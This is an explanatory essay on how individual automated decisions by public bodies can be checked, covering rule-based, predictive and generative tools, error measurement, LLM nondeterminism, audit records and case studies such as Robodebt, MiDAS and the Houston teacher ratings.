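# Judging individual automated decisions by public bodies when they cannot be fully re-checked

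## Automated tools in public decisions

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make official decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Welfare agencies use it to work out payments and look for fraud, and immigration departments use it to process applications. Dent (2024), in *Automating public services*, lists British examples ranging from social care assessments to benefit fraud. Little information about these systems is public. Of the 55 systems then on a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, Dent found only one with a high level of transparency.

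Many of these decisions are easy to check. For example, anyone with the figures and the tables can redo a pension calculation. Others are harder to check because nobody knows the right answer, the record has gaps, or the software gives a different output when it is run again. A person refused a benefit still wants to know whether the refusal was right, and the agency should want to know too.

### Rules, scores and drafts

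Public bodies use three kinds of tool: rule-based calculation, predictive scoring and generative text. They differ in how the software turns a case into an output and in what the official receives.

A rule-based tool applies instructions that people wrote beforehand. For example, one rule might add a set amount if the claimant lives alone, and another might put her in the next band if her score on a given scale is above eleven. The same entries always give the same result, and someone with the rules and enough time could work it out on paper.

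Australia uses an automated tool to set how much help an older person gets at home. According to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025), an assessor interviews the person and enters the findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm turns the entries into one of eight funding levels. A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. The health department says this is a process laid down in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence, and the Australian National Audit Office also calls the algorithm rules-based. In May 2025 the official guide for assessors still allowed them to adjust the result, but they cannot do so under the scheme that began on 1 November 2025. *What are human assessors good for*, an article in The Medical Republic, reports that this change led a senator to ask at a hearing what the point of the assessors was.

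Predictive scoring software derives its rule from past cases instead of following one that a person wrote. Developers give it a large number of cases with known outcomes, and it finds combinations of characteristics that went with the outcome. It then gives each new case a score. In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the National Audit Office counted one such machine learning model in use at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and four more in development and testing.

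The model in use concerns advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for part of it early. The model estimates the probability of fraud for each request, and requests above a threshold go to an official, who approves or declines them. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the transparency record that the Department for Work and Pensions published in December 2025, the official sees neither the score nor any sign that a model selected the request, and the Department mixes in control cases so that officials can infer little from receiving a request.

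Generative tools produce text. A large language model, which is software trained on a large body of writing to continue a passage plausibly, reads documents and writes a summary, a letter or a set of reasons. In March 2026 Nevada's employment agency was about to introduce a Google-run tool of this kind for unemployment benefit appeals. An official called a referee hears the appeal over Zoom, and the software compares the transcript with relevant cases and state and federal law, then produces a recommended decision, as Route Fifty explained in *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The referee receives a complete draft ruling and must sign it before it takes effect.

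The Nevada agency estimates that its AI tool for unemployment appeals takes five minutes to produce a ruling and that human review takes another ten to thirty, according to The Nevada Independent's article *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. When staff tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not use all the documents. The agency's director told the paper that both faults had since been fixed, but that getting accurate rulings from the tool was taking much longer than expected.

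Some generative tools summarise a case rather than draft a ruling. In *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), the vendor, Novatio Solutions, says its software questions claimants and then gives the adjudicator a case summary and a timeline. The British Home Office has tried similar summarising tools on asylum cases. An official who reads only the summary will base the decision on whatever it contains, even though a summary looks more modest than a draft ruling.

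### From output to decision

The output is what the software produces in a case, such as an amount, a score, a flag, a summary, or a draft. The decision is the official act that affects the person, whether or not a human signs it. The distinction matters because an agency can truthfully report that humans make all its decisions even when the outputs determine most of what matters in them.

Sometimes a tool's output is itself the decision. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal administration, reported on income support payments that a system had cancelled automatically. The job seeker's circumstances were not considered, and no official reviewed the output before the payments stopped. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* gives a short account.

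In the aged care tool, a human assessor uses judgement in making the entries but cannot change the result. In October 2026 the same Ombudsman found the department's administration of the scheme unreasonable and recommended changing the law to let assessors substitute their own decision. *Aide à domicile* (SocialMag, 2026) describes one of the complaints, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. The system had given her a wait of ten to eleven months. The advantage of locking the result is consistency, because two people with the same answers get the same level whichever assessor they see. But this helps only if the entries capture what differs between the people, and an assessor who can see that they don't has no way to act on it. The government now expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to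 EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

The British fraud model is at the other extreme, because an official decides every referred request without knowing the score. This removes the most obvious way for a score to sway someone, but the model still selects requests for review. A request that no fraud control picks out is typically paid the same day. If the model flags a request, an official may decline it, and if the official approves it, the money typically comes a day later. Two honest claimants with the same entitlement can therefore face different risks of a wrongful refusal because of the model, even though an official makes any decision to refuse.

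Generated text affects the decision more directly because it supplies the facts and the reasons. In February 2026, according to an advice column in the Jamaica Gleaner (Powell, 2026), Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The department said that her job duties did not match her application. The duties it attributed to her included "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels", as quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, haroldbasset's Slashdot post about the Toronto Star's report. The refusal letter disclosed the use of generative AI and said that an officer had reviewed the file, according to the immigration advice site Moving2Canada (2026).

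Press accounts blame the AI for the control circuits. If they are right, this was a hallucination, or generated text with no support in its sources. But if a clerk had pasted in a page from someone else's file, the officer's review would have failed in the same way, and the letter would have looked just as official.

The signature makes a difference in law. Law360 Canada reports that Canadian courts continue to accept technology-assisted processing where a human officer remains responsible for the final decision. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer with Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a Nevada district court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own on questions of fact. If the referee adopts a false statement generated by the software as a finding, the court may therefore be unable to overturn it.

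### Counting errors

To call an output wrong, someone must compare it with the right answer. Ground truth is that answer, where one exists and people can find it. If a tool sorts ten people by whether they are over 65, their birth certificates can show how many it got right. But medical reports may disagree about whether pain keeps someone from working, and no further document settles which report is correct.

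The other basic measures all depend on somebody knowing the correct answer for each case. In an invented batch of 1,000 benefit claims, 20 are fraudulent and a tool flags 60.

| | Tool flags the claim | Tool passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Honest | 45 | 935 | 980 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The 45 honest claims the tool flags are false positives, and the 5 fraudulent claims it passes are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all claims the tool sorts correctly, here 15 plus 935 out of 1,000, or 95%. The base rate is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

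A tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate, compared with 95% for this one, because it would sort all 980 honest claims correctly, but it would catch no fraud. When a tool looks for something rare, its accuracy mostly reflects that rarity. Accuracy also doesn't show who bears the errors. Three in four of the people this tool flags have done nothing wrong. That proportion is realistic: Dent cites an earlier British system for finding fraudulent housing benefit claims in which two-thirds of the flagged claims were genuine, and those households were investigated for nothing.

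In real agencies the column of right answers is usually a stand-in. The Department for Work and Pensions, in its fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if an official then declined the payment. That is a sensible thing to count, and probably the best available at that scale, but it measures agreement between the model and an official. An honest claimant who failed to convince the official goes down as a fraud correctly found. To look for false negatives, the Department also sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, which is more than many agencies do. (If nobody ever examines the cases that a tool passes, its false negatives stay invisible and it looks better than it is.)

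The Department reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent advances as a random sample. That ratio would be the same whether the fraud rates were 29 per 100 referrals and 10 per 100 in the sample, or 2.9 and 1. In the first case 71 of every 100 flagged claimants would be honest, and in the second about 97. The same assessment found that errors fell unevenly across age groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have a request referred, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in a refusal. The Department concluded that the model was not working as well as it should for some age groups and committed to retraining it.

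Nevada's contract with Google required a 90% success rate, where a success is a draft ruling that state workers deemed correct. This rate too measures agreement with the workers. If they rejected ten of 100 draft rulings, the tool would still pass.

A rule-based tool avoids only part of this difficulty. Anyone can check whether the software applied the rules. This shows whether the Australian tool assigned a person the level that the rules prescribe for the information entered, but not whether that level suits her needs. The Ombudsman's inquiry did not measure the clinical soundness of the algorithm and called for an independent evaluation instead.

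### An invented case

The following case is invented, including the benefit and its rules.

Mrs Dunn is 54 and has rheumatoid arthritis, which is much worse on some days than on others. She claims a disability benefit for people who cannot walk 200 metres on most days. The agency refuses her claim. Her file contains four documents.

The longest document is an eleven-page transcript of a telephone interview. On page seven, the interviewer asks about shopping, and Mrs Dunn answers that on a good day she walks to the corner shop, about 300 metres away, and that she had three good days last week. The interviewer moves on to cooking and never asks how far she gets on the other four days.

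Next is a half-page summary that a language model generated from the transcript. It includes the line "Walks 300 metres to local shop." A predictive model also gave the claim a risk score of 0.70, which the agency describes as a 70% probability that the claim contains a serious misstatement. Unlike the British fraud score, this score is on the front page of the file, where the official can see it.

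The last document is the refusal letter, which the language model drafted and an official signed. The stated reason is that Mrs Dunn can walk more than 200 metres. The letter cites paragraph 14 of a policy document on conditions that vary from day to day, but does not quote it.

The file does not show whether the official opened the transcript, gave the score any weight or looked up paragraph 14. Nobody measured how far Mrs Dunn could walk in the weeks before the decision, and nobody can measure it now. She may have managed 250 metres even on bad days, in which case the agency reached the right result from a poor summary, or she may have barely been able to reach the front door. How could anyone tell whether the refusal was right?

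## Why some decisions cannot be fully re-checked

Mrs Dunn's adviser might begin by asking the agency to re-run the language model, which means giving it the same interview transcript again and comparing the two summaries. If the second summary also contains the line "Walks 300 metres to local shop", the adviser will know that the model produced the same line twice, but not how far Mrs Dunn can walk.

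The adviser could also trace the line, which means following it back to the inputs, rules and sources that produced it. It comes from page seven of the transcript, where Mrs Dunn mentioned walking to a shop 300 metres away on a good day. Verifying the line means establishing that it is correct, which requires knowing how far she could walk on most days, and page seven doesn't contain that information.

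An output can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Suppose a programmer enters a weekly allowance as £29 when the regulations set it at £92. The software pays £29 to everyone who qualifies, and re-running it produces the same amount. Tracing the payment leads to the £29 in the rule table, but somebody has to compare the table with the regulations to find the error. Similarly, a claimant may be honest even when there is a full list of the characteristics that raised their risk score.

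One check can also succeed when another fails. A clerk with the regulations can verify a payment by hand years after the agency has scrapped the software. A language model may word a letter differently on every run but still cite the right paragraph each time.

### Outcomes that the decision prevents

Sometimes a decision prevents the evidence that would show whether it was right. A judge who detains a defendant for fear he won't come to court never finds out whether he would have come. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) using lending and hiring, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) using child welfare.

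| Decision | What nobody knows beforehand | The outcome appears if | The outcome stays hidden if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Will the defendant come to court? | the defendant goes free | the defendant stays in jail |
| Loan | Will the borrower repay? | the lender grants the loan | the lender refuses it |
| Job | Will the candidate do the work well? | the employer hires the candidate | the employer rejects the candidate |
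| Child welfare report | Will the child need foster care? | the agency investigates | the agency closes the report |

The hidden errors differ by type of decision. In bail cases, they are unnecessary detentions, which nobody will ever count. In child welfare, the agency follows up the families it investigates, so the hidden errors are the cases where it closed a report about a child who was in danger.

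The same gap affects software that developers train on past cases. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes, developers want P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y for a person with recorded characteristics X. Their data instead give them P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of that outcome among people with those characteristics whom an official had already let through (D = 1).

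Suppose a hundred defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, partly because their families came to the hearing, which nobody writes down. Six of the 60 later miss their court date, so the recorded risk is 10%. The true risk for the whole hundred could be anywhere from 6%, if all 40 detained defendants would have appeared, to 46%, if none would have, and nothing in the records narrows that range.

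*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers this case, where a judge may have seen something that is missing from the data. For certain ways of counting errors, its method can still narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single number requires assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics are alike on average whether or not the judge released them, and that every kind of person had some chance of release. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a large group, but they don't show whether a particular man in jail was one of the 40 who would have turned up.

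### Judgements, lost inputs and unpublished methods

How far Mrs Dunn could walk was a fact, even though nobody measured it. Some legal tests don't turn on a fact of that kind. The review route that the Australian government plans for home care is meant for exceptional circumstances, and no measurement will settle which circumstances are exceptional. Two careful officials can read the same file, agree on every event in it and still reach different answers, and the law may permit both. A panel of officials could show how often the software agrees with the panel, but if the panel splits six to four there is no hidden correct answer that the four have missed. (Some answers are still plainly wrong, for example one that rests on somebody else's medical history.)

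In other cases a right answer exists, but the material needed to find it does not. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes one such case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. The reports were the only evidence of drug use, and by the time the controllers contested them, the samples no longer existed. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had been able to cross-examine its director, but a US appeals court still overturned the dismissals, because nobody can tell from a description of a laboratory's usual methods whether someone swapped two samples.

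With a language model, the equivalent of the sample includes the input document, the prompt (the instructions given to the model with the document), the settings and the model version. Open Rights Group, a British organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, warns that Microsoft's Azure service regularly updates and replaces the models it hosts. The Home Office's asylum tools run on Azure, so their behaviour could change without the Home Office knowing. This is an inference from how Azure works, not evidence that a summary ever changed, but an agency that had kept the transcripts without the version numbers could not rule out such a change. Even a version number helps only while the supplier still offers that version.

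The prompt may also be secret. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the Home Office refused to disclose the prompts for its tools and released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out. An outsider who runs a similar prompt on a similar model is testing a different tool.

### The Houston teachers

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* concerned teachers who had to answer ratings based partly on a secret method. From 2011 to 2015, the district rated them partly with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the average growth across the state for that grade or course. The software then produced an index based on the ratio of the teacher's score to its standard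 error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The index determined which of five bands the teacher was placed in.

Suppose a teacher's students gained three points less than the state average. If the standard error is 1.51 points, the teacher's index is −1.99, which is rated "below" average. If the standard error is 1.49 points, the index is −2.01 and the teacher falls into the lowest band, "well below". The teachers' expert told the court that there was no meaningful difference between those two results.

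In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Of the teachers rated ineffective, 20.3% left in the school year 2011–12, 24.4% in 2012–13 and 25% in 2013–14. The union and a group of teachers sued the district in 2014; Education Week (2017) puts the number of teachers at nine.

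SAS treated its code as a trade secret and showed it to neither the teachers nor the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores it received, and that a teacher could not reproduce a score from the available information. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district also could not simply correct a mistake, because each score depended on comparisons with other teachers. Changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter everyone else's score.

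The district argued that a single drug test decided the outcome in *Banks*, while the EVAAS score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court did not believe that any hearing officer would feel free to disregard the score that the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. The district also argued that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The court agreed, but concluded that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, it should abandon that policy without disclosing the secret.

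The ruling was narrow. The district had asked for judgment without a trial, and in May 2017 the court refused only on the claim of procedural due process, the right to a fair chance to contest the loss of one's job. That claim survived because the teachers could not check how their scores were calculated, and the court did not decide whether any score was wrong. A footnote defines accuracy, for this claim, as correct calculation by the vendor's own method from the right data with properly tested software. Whether the score measured effective teaching was "a separate question". The court granted the district's request on every other claim, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. It held that governments may use blunt tools, and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results.

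The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss a teacher over a value-added score if the teacher has no independent way to test or challenge it. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The agreement still allowed a score that teachers could test, but the local union's president said no contractor was willing or able to meet that condition. By then the district had ended its contract with SAS.

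### Different answers to the same input

An EVAAS score was at least a fixed number, but a language model can produce different text each time it receives the same document, for two reasons.

The better-known reason is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every possible next token, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. If "walks" has a probability of 60% and "can" 30%, about three runs in ten will continue with "can", and everything after that word may differ. An operator can remove the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens, to zero. The software then always takes the most probable token. Alternatively, the operator can fix the seed, the number from which a computer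 derives its random choices.

The other reason is rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed does not prevent it. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost to rounding and the answer is 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

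The order of the additions depends mostly on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains how. A server processes requests from many users together, in batches, because this is faster. The small programs that do the arithmetic on its chips, called kernels, divide up long sums in whatever way is quickest for a batch of that size. If forty other people send requests at the same moment as the agency, the additions for Mrs Dunn's transcript may run in a different order than they would at midnight. This changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can determine which one the model picks.

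The company measured the effect by giving one model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in eight. With kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

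Both birthplaces are true, so that first difference was harmless. But a summary of a disability interview might be just as evenly balanced between keeping the words "on a good day" and omitting them, and server traffic would then help determine whether the official sees them. One prompt about a physicist isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

Repeatable output takes longer to produce. In the same experiments, a batch of 1,000 shorter requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved repeatable version, about 62% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, later cut the extra time to about 34%. It concludes that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

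Much of the work in 2026 has gone into reducing the slowdown caused by repeatable output. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) showed that a single request for repeatable output could slow down every other request in the batch, cutting the amount of text the server produced per second by 56%. Its method imposes repeatability only on the requests that need it. In August, *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the ordinary fast kernels and added dummy entries to each batch so that the batch size stayed constant while text was being generated. It also processed each incoming document on its own. Together, these changes raised output by 15% to 324% over the earlier repeatable method. The guarantee of repeatability holds only while the hardware, kernel versions and number format stay the same, so an agency that replaces its servers between a decision and an appeal would lose it.

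The existing repeatable modes may also not deliver what they promise. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four such set-ups in September, two from SGLang and two from its rival vLLM, by comparing the raw numbers from which the software picks each token. On one small model, three of the four matched in every comparison. The other matched in only 3 of 384 cases when the researchers fed a finished text back to the model to recompute its numbers, which is roughly what an auditor holding a saved summary might do. On a second model, all four showed mismatches in every kind of test, though a mismatch in the raw numbers doesn't always change a word. The researchers' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that it must, given certain assumptions about the surrounding software. They also state that a system could meet their definition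 of repeatability and still give the wrong numbers every time.

Making a model's output repeatable does not make it better justified. If a model is evenly balanced between two summaries, a server set up to give repeatable results will produce the same one every time. The agency then loses its only sign that the choice was close, which was that repeated runs gave different summaries.

### What records restore

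Most of these obstacles are easier to prevent than to remove. An agency that saves the input, prompt, settings, seed and version numbers has most of what it needs for a re-run, if the supplier still offers the model. It should also save the output, so that nobody has to regenerate the original summary to find out what the official read.

Links from each statement in a summary to its source make tracing possible. The Home Office left them out of the pilot of its asylum summaries. According to the official evaluation, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), the designers did this deliberately to reduce technical complexity. A decision-maker who doubted a sentence therefore had to search the transcript for its source. In Mrs Dunn's case, a link beside "Walks 300 metres to local shop" would have led directly to the words "on a good day". No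 link could have shown how far she walked on other days, because the interviewer never asked.

The European Union's AI Act will make some records compulsory. Providers of high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess entitlement to essential benefits or to examine asylum claims, will have to build in automatic logging of events. Providers and the bodies that use their systems will each have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act sets out what the logs are for, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so a benefits agency could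 lawfully keep a log with too little detail to re-run a decision. An agency that keeps its logs for only six months may also have deleted them before a year-long appeal ends.

Another weakness of a log is that the agency being challenged usually controls it. A cryptographic commitment addresses this. The agency runs a file through a function that turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string on the day of the decision. If the agency mixes in a secret random number first, nobody can work out the file from the string. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same string either, so when the agency later hands the file to a court, the court can recompute the string to check whether the file has changed. Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed that public bodies combine such commitments with zero-knowledge proofs,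 so that people could confirm that an agency had applied the rule it committed to without seeing the rule.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the idea to a large language model. For a decision by a public body, the procedure would go like this:

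1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour.
2. The agency fixes the input, for example the transcript and the prompt, and the supplier runs the model on it.
3. The supplier expresses the run as a very large set of equations, which hold only if every step of the arithmetic was carried out properly.
4. From these the supplier computes a short proof that it knows parameters which match the commitment and which turn this input into this output.
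5. The claimant's expert checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. A supplier that had used another model or changed the output would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

If the output depends on random sampling, the commitment must also include the seed. Otherwise the supplier could run the model twenty times, pick the output it preferred and give a valid proof for that one.

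The main practical obstacle is time. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), one system took under 15 minutes to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, while another took 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. A half-page summary of 300 tokens would take twelve and a half hours to prove at the slower rate. This delay might be acceptable for one disputed decision, but it would hardly be acceptable for every asylum interview.

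In Houston, such a proof would have answered the trade-secret objection, because SAS could have shown that it had run its committed program on the committed data without revealing the code. But this falls short even of what the court meant by accuracy. If a clerk had entered one student's test result under the wrong teacher, or a programmer had made a mistake in the code before SAS committed to it, the proof would still have passed. It would also have passed in Mrs Dunn's case, because the agency's model did produce "Walks 300 metres to local shop" from an eleven-page interview.

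## System errors, fabricated content and omissions

Mrs Dunn told the interviewer that she walks 300 metres to the shop "on a good day". The model included the distance in its summary but left out "on a good day". If it had invented the distance, her adviser could have caught the error by searching the transcript for the number. To catch the omission, the adviser has to read the transcript and compare it with the summary.

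The table lists six things that can be wrong in a single case, with an invented example of each from Mrs Dunn's file.

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The transcript has "300 metres" where she said "30" | Compare the entry with the recording, payslip or certificate behind it |
| A rule that misstates the law | The software counts only her best day | Apply the law by hand to the correct entries and compare the results |
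| A model's misjudgement | Her honest claim gets a risk score of 0.70 | Investigate the claim and see whether it contains a misstatement |
| Fabricated content | "Walks her dog every morning", when the transcript mentions no dog | Look in the sources for each statement in the output |
| Omission | "Walks 300 metres to local shop", without "on a good day" | Look in the output for each fact in the sources that matters |
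| A correct output that the official misreads | The summary includes "on a good day", and the official still treats 300 metres as her usual distance | Compare the official's reasons with the output |

It helps to check the data first, because someone who applies the law by hand to an incorrect entry will get the same wrong result as the software and may conclude that there was no error.

Software can malfunction even when the data and the rules are correct. The Justice Gap's *Home Office required to apologise over ‘devastating’ asylum approval errors* describes people who received residence permits in the post and then a letter telling them to cut the cards up. The Home Office attributed this to a "technical fault in our system". The article also reports that a Home Office contractor told an Iranian couple by telephone that they had asylum, then told them two days later that this was a mistake.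 The Home Office granted them asylum about two months after that. The first call was still an error, because nobody had yet made the decision it announced.

### A debt that does not exist

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts from accurate income figures. People on income support there report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's payment depends on what they earned in it. The tax office holds yearly figures. From July 2016, unless a person supplied better figures, the welfare agency's software spread their taxed income evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the average with their fortnightly reports. If the average was higher, the software calculated an overpayment.

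Suppose a casual worker has jobs in 10 of the year's 26 fortnights and earns $1,560 in each. In the other 16 she earns nothing, correctly reports nothing and claims a benefit. The benefit, with rates invented to keep the sums simple, is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The software then works as follows:

1. It divides her yearly income of $15,600 by 26, which gives $600 a fortnight.
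2. It applies the benefit rule to $600. The reduction is half of $500, or $250, so she should have received $250.
3. She received $500, so it records an overpayment of $250 in each fortnight on benefit.
4. It multiplies $250 by 16 and produces a debt of $4,000.

She owes nothing, even though her income for the year and the arithmetic are correct and a re-run would give $4,000 again. The software's rule is wrong, because the law depends on what she earned in each fortnight and the software used a figure she did not earn in any of them.

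Suppose a second worker actually earns $600 every fortnight, and for 16 fortnights he claims the benefit and reports no earnings. His yearly income is also $15,600, but he does owe $4,000. The software receives the same figures for both workers, so it cannot tell them apart. Only payslips or bank statements could show the difference, and Robodebt left recipients to find them, sometimes from years for which the tax office no longer expected people to have kept records.

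Before Robodebt, the agency's staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The new system could send 20,000 notices a week. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders that debts based on averaged income were unlawful, and in May 2020 it announced that it would repay 470,000 of them. Some of the people repaid may really have been overpaid, like the second worker, but their average income couldn't show whether they had been.

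### Michigan's fraud findings

While Robodebt got amounts wrong, software in Michigan made findings about whether people were dishonest. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and until August 2015 let it decide many fraud cases with no human involvement. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), relying on the claimants' account, as it had to at that stage of the case. When the software found a mismatch between what a claimant and an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer came within ten days, it entered a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

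To commit fraud, a person has to mislead the agency knowingly. A mismatch doesn't show that, since an employer may have made the mistake, and an unanswered questionnaire doesn't show it either, since the claimant may never have seen it. So even where MiDAS had found a genuine mismatch, its rule for identifying fraud left out the legal requirement that the claimant acted knowingly.

The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. By August 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 such findings and reported that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. The agency was checking its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. The error rate may have been lower when staff were involved because they corrected some of the software's errors, or because they handled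 a different mix of cases, in which more people had committed fraud.

A predictive score can fail without any such rule. Suppose an investigator goes through Mrs Dunn's claim and finds nothing false in it. Her score of 0.70 then pointed to an honest person, although every entry was right and the software did its sums correctly. No statute lays down what her score should have been, so there is nothing to compare it with except the facts of her claim. (One honest claimant doesn't prove the score wrong, either. If 0.70 means what the agency takes it to mean, three in ten of the people who get it are honest.)

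### What counts as fabricated

Generated text can depart from its source by contradicting it or by adding to it. Researchers often call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Mrs Dunn told the interviewer that she had three good days last week. A summary that gives her five contradicts the transcript, and one in which she walks a dog adds an unsupported detail. The contradiction is easier to prove, because the adviser can point to the line on page seven. Somebody would have to read all eleven pages to confirm that the transcript doesn't support the detail about the dog.

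Fabricated content and omissions are both failures of faithfulness, which is agreement between a text and its source. Truth is agreement between a text and the world, and a statement can be faithful without being true, or the reverse.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the transcript | "Says she walked to the shop on a good day", and she did | "Says the shop is 300 metres away", but she misjudged and it is 180 |
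| Not faithful to the transcript | "Has trouble holding a pen", which is so, but nobody mentioned it | "Walks her dog every morning", and she has no dog |

The sentence about the pen is true and might even help her, but it is fabricated content under the definition used here because nothing in the interview supports it. The model had no evidence about her hands. It wrote a plausible sentence about a person with arthritis, and would have written the same sentence about a claimant whose hands were fine.

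This definition would be too strict if it banned everything absent from the file. A summary can describe rheumatoid arthritis as a long-term illness even if Mrs Dunn never did, because any textbook confirms it. But anything particular to her needs support in the file, and any claim about a policy or a judgment needs a published source.

An omission is a fault only when the missing fact matters to the decision, which depends on the legal test. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that summarising an asylum case "necessarily requires omission, simplification, and selection", but this is equally true of a summary by a careful person. A half-page summary of eleven pages has to leave things out, and nobody is worse off because it omits what Mrs Dunn cooks. Omitting "on a good day" is a fault because her benefit depends on how far she can walk on most days, though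 it would not be one if the benefit depended only on her age.

"Walks 300 metres to local shop" is a borderline case between fabrication and omission. A reader will take it as what she normally does, which the transcript doesn't support. One way to classify such a line is to put the missing words back. If the statement then agrees with the source, the fault is an omission. By this test the dog is a fabrication, because it doesn't appear in the transcript at all.

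Whether an AI summary omits evidence or misstates it can affect what a lawyer argues. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports on a legal opinion about such summaries in asylum cases. The opinion suggests that if a summary leaves evidence out, the official may have failed to take it into account, and that a decision based on an inaccurate summary may rest on "material errors of fact". Applicants don't receive the summaries, so they cannot correct omissions or inaccuracies.

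### Why language models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the most discussed recent explanation, argues that training and testing both reward guessing.

Some errors originate in training. A model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as how to spell a common word, from many examples. But a little-known person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears only once in the training text, the model has little basis for telling it from other plausible dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that wrote only valid statements could also sort valid statements from invalid ones, so where the sorting is hard, the model must make some errors in writing. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

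The same thing could happen with the title of an official document. A model can learn from thousands of genuine titles that a policy note's title includes a country, a month and a year, but not whether the department published a note for a particular country in a particular month.

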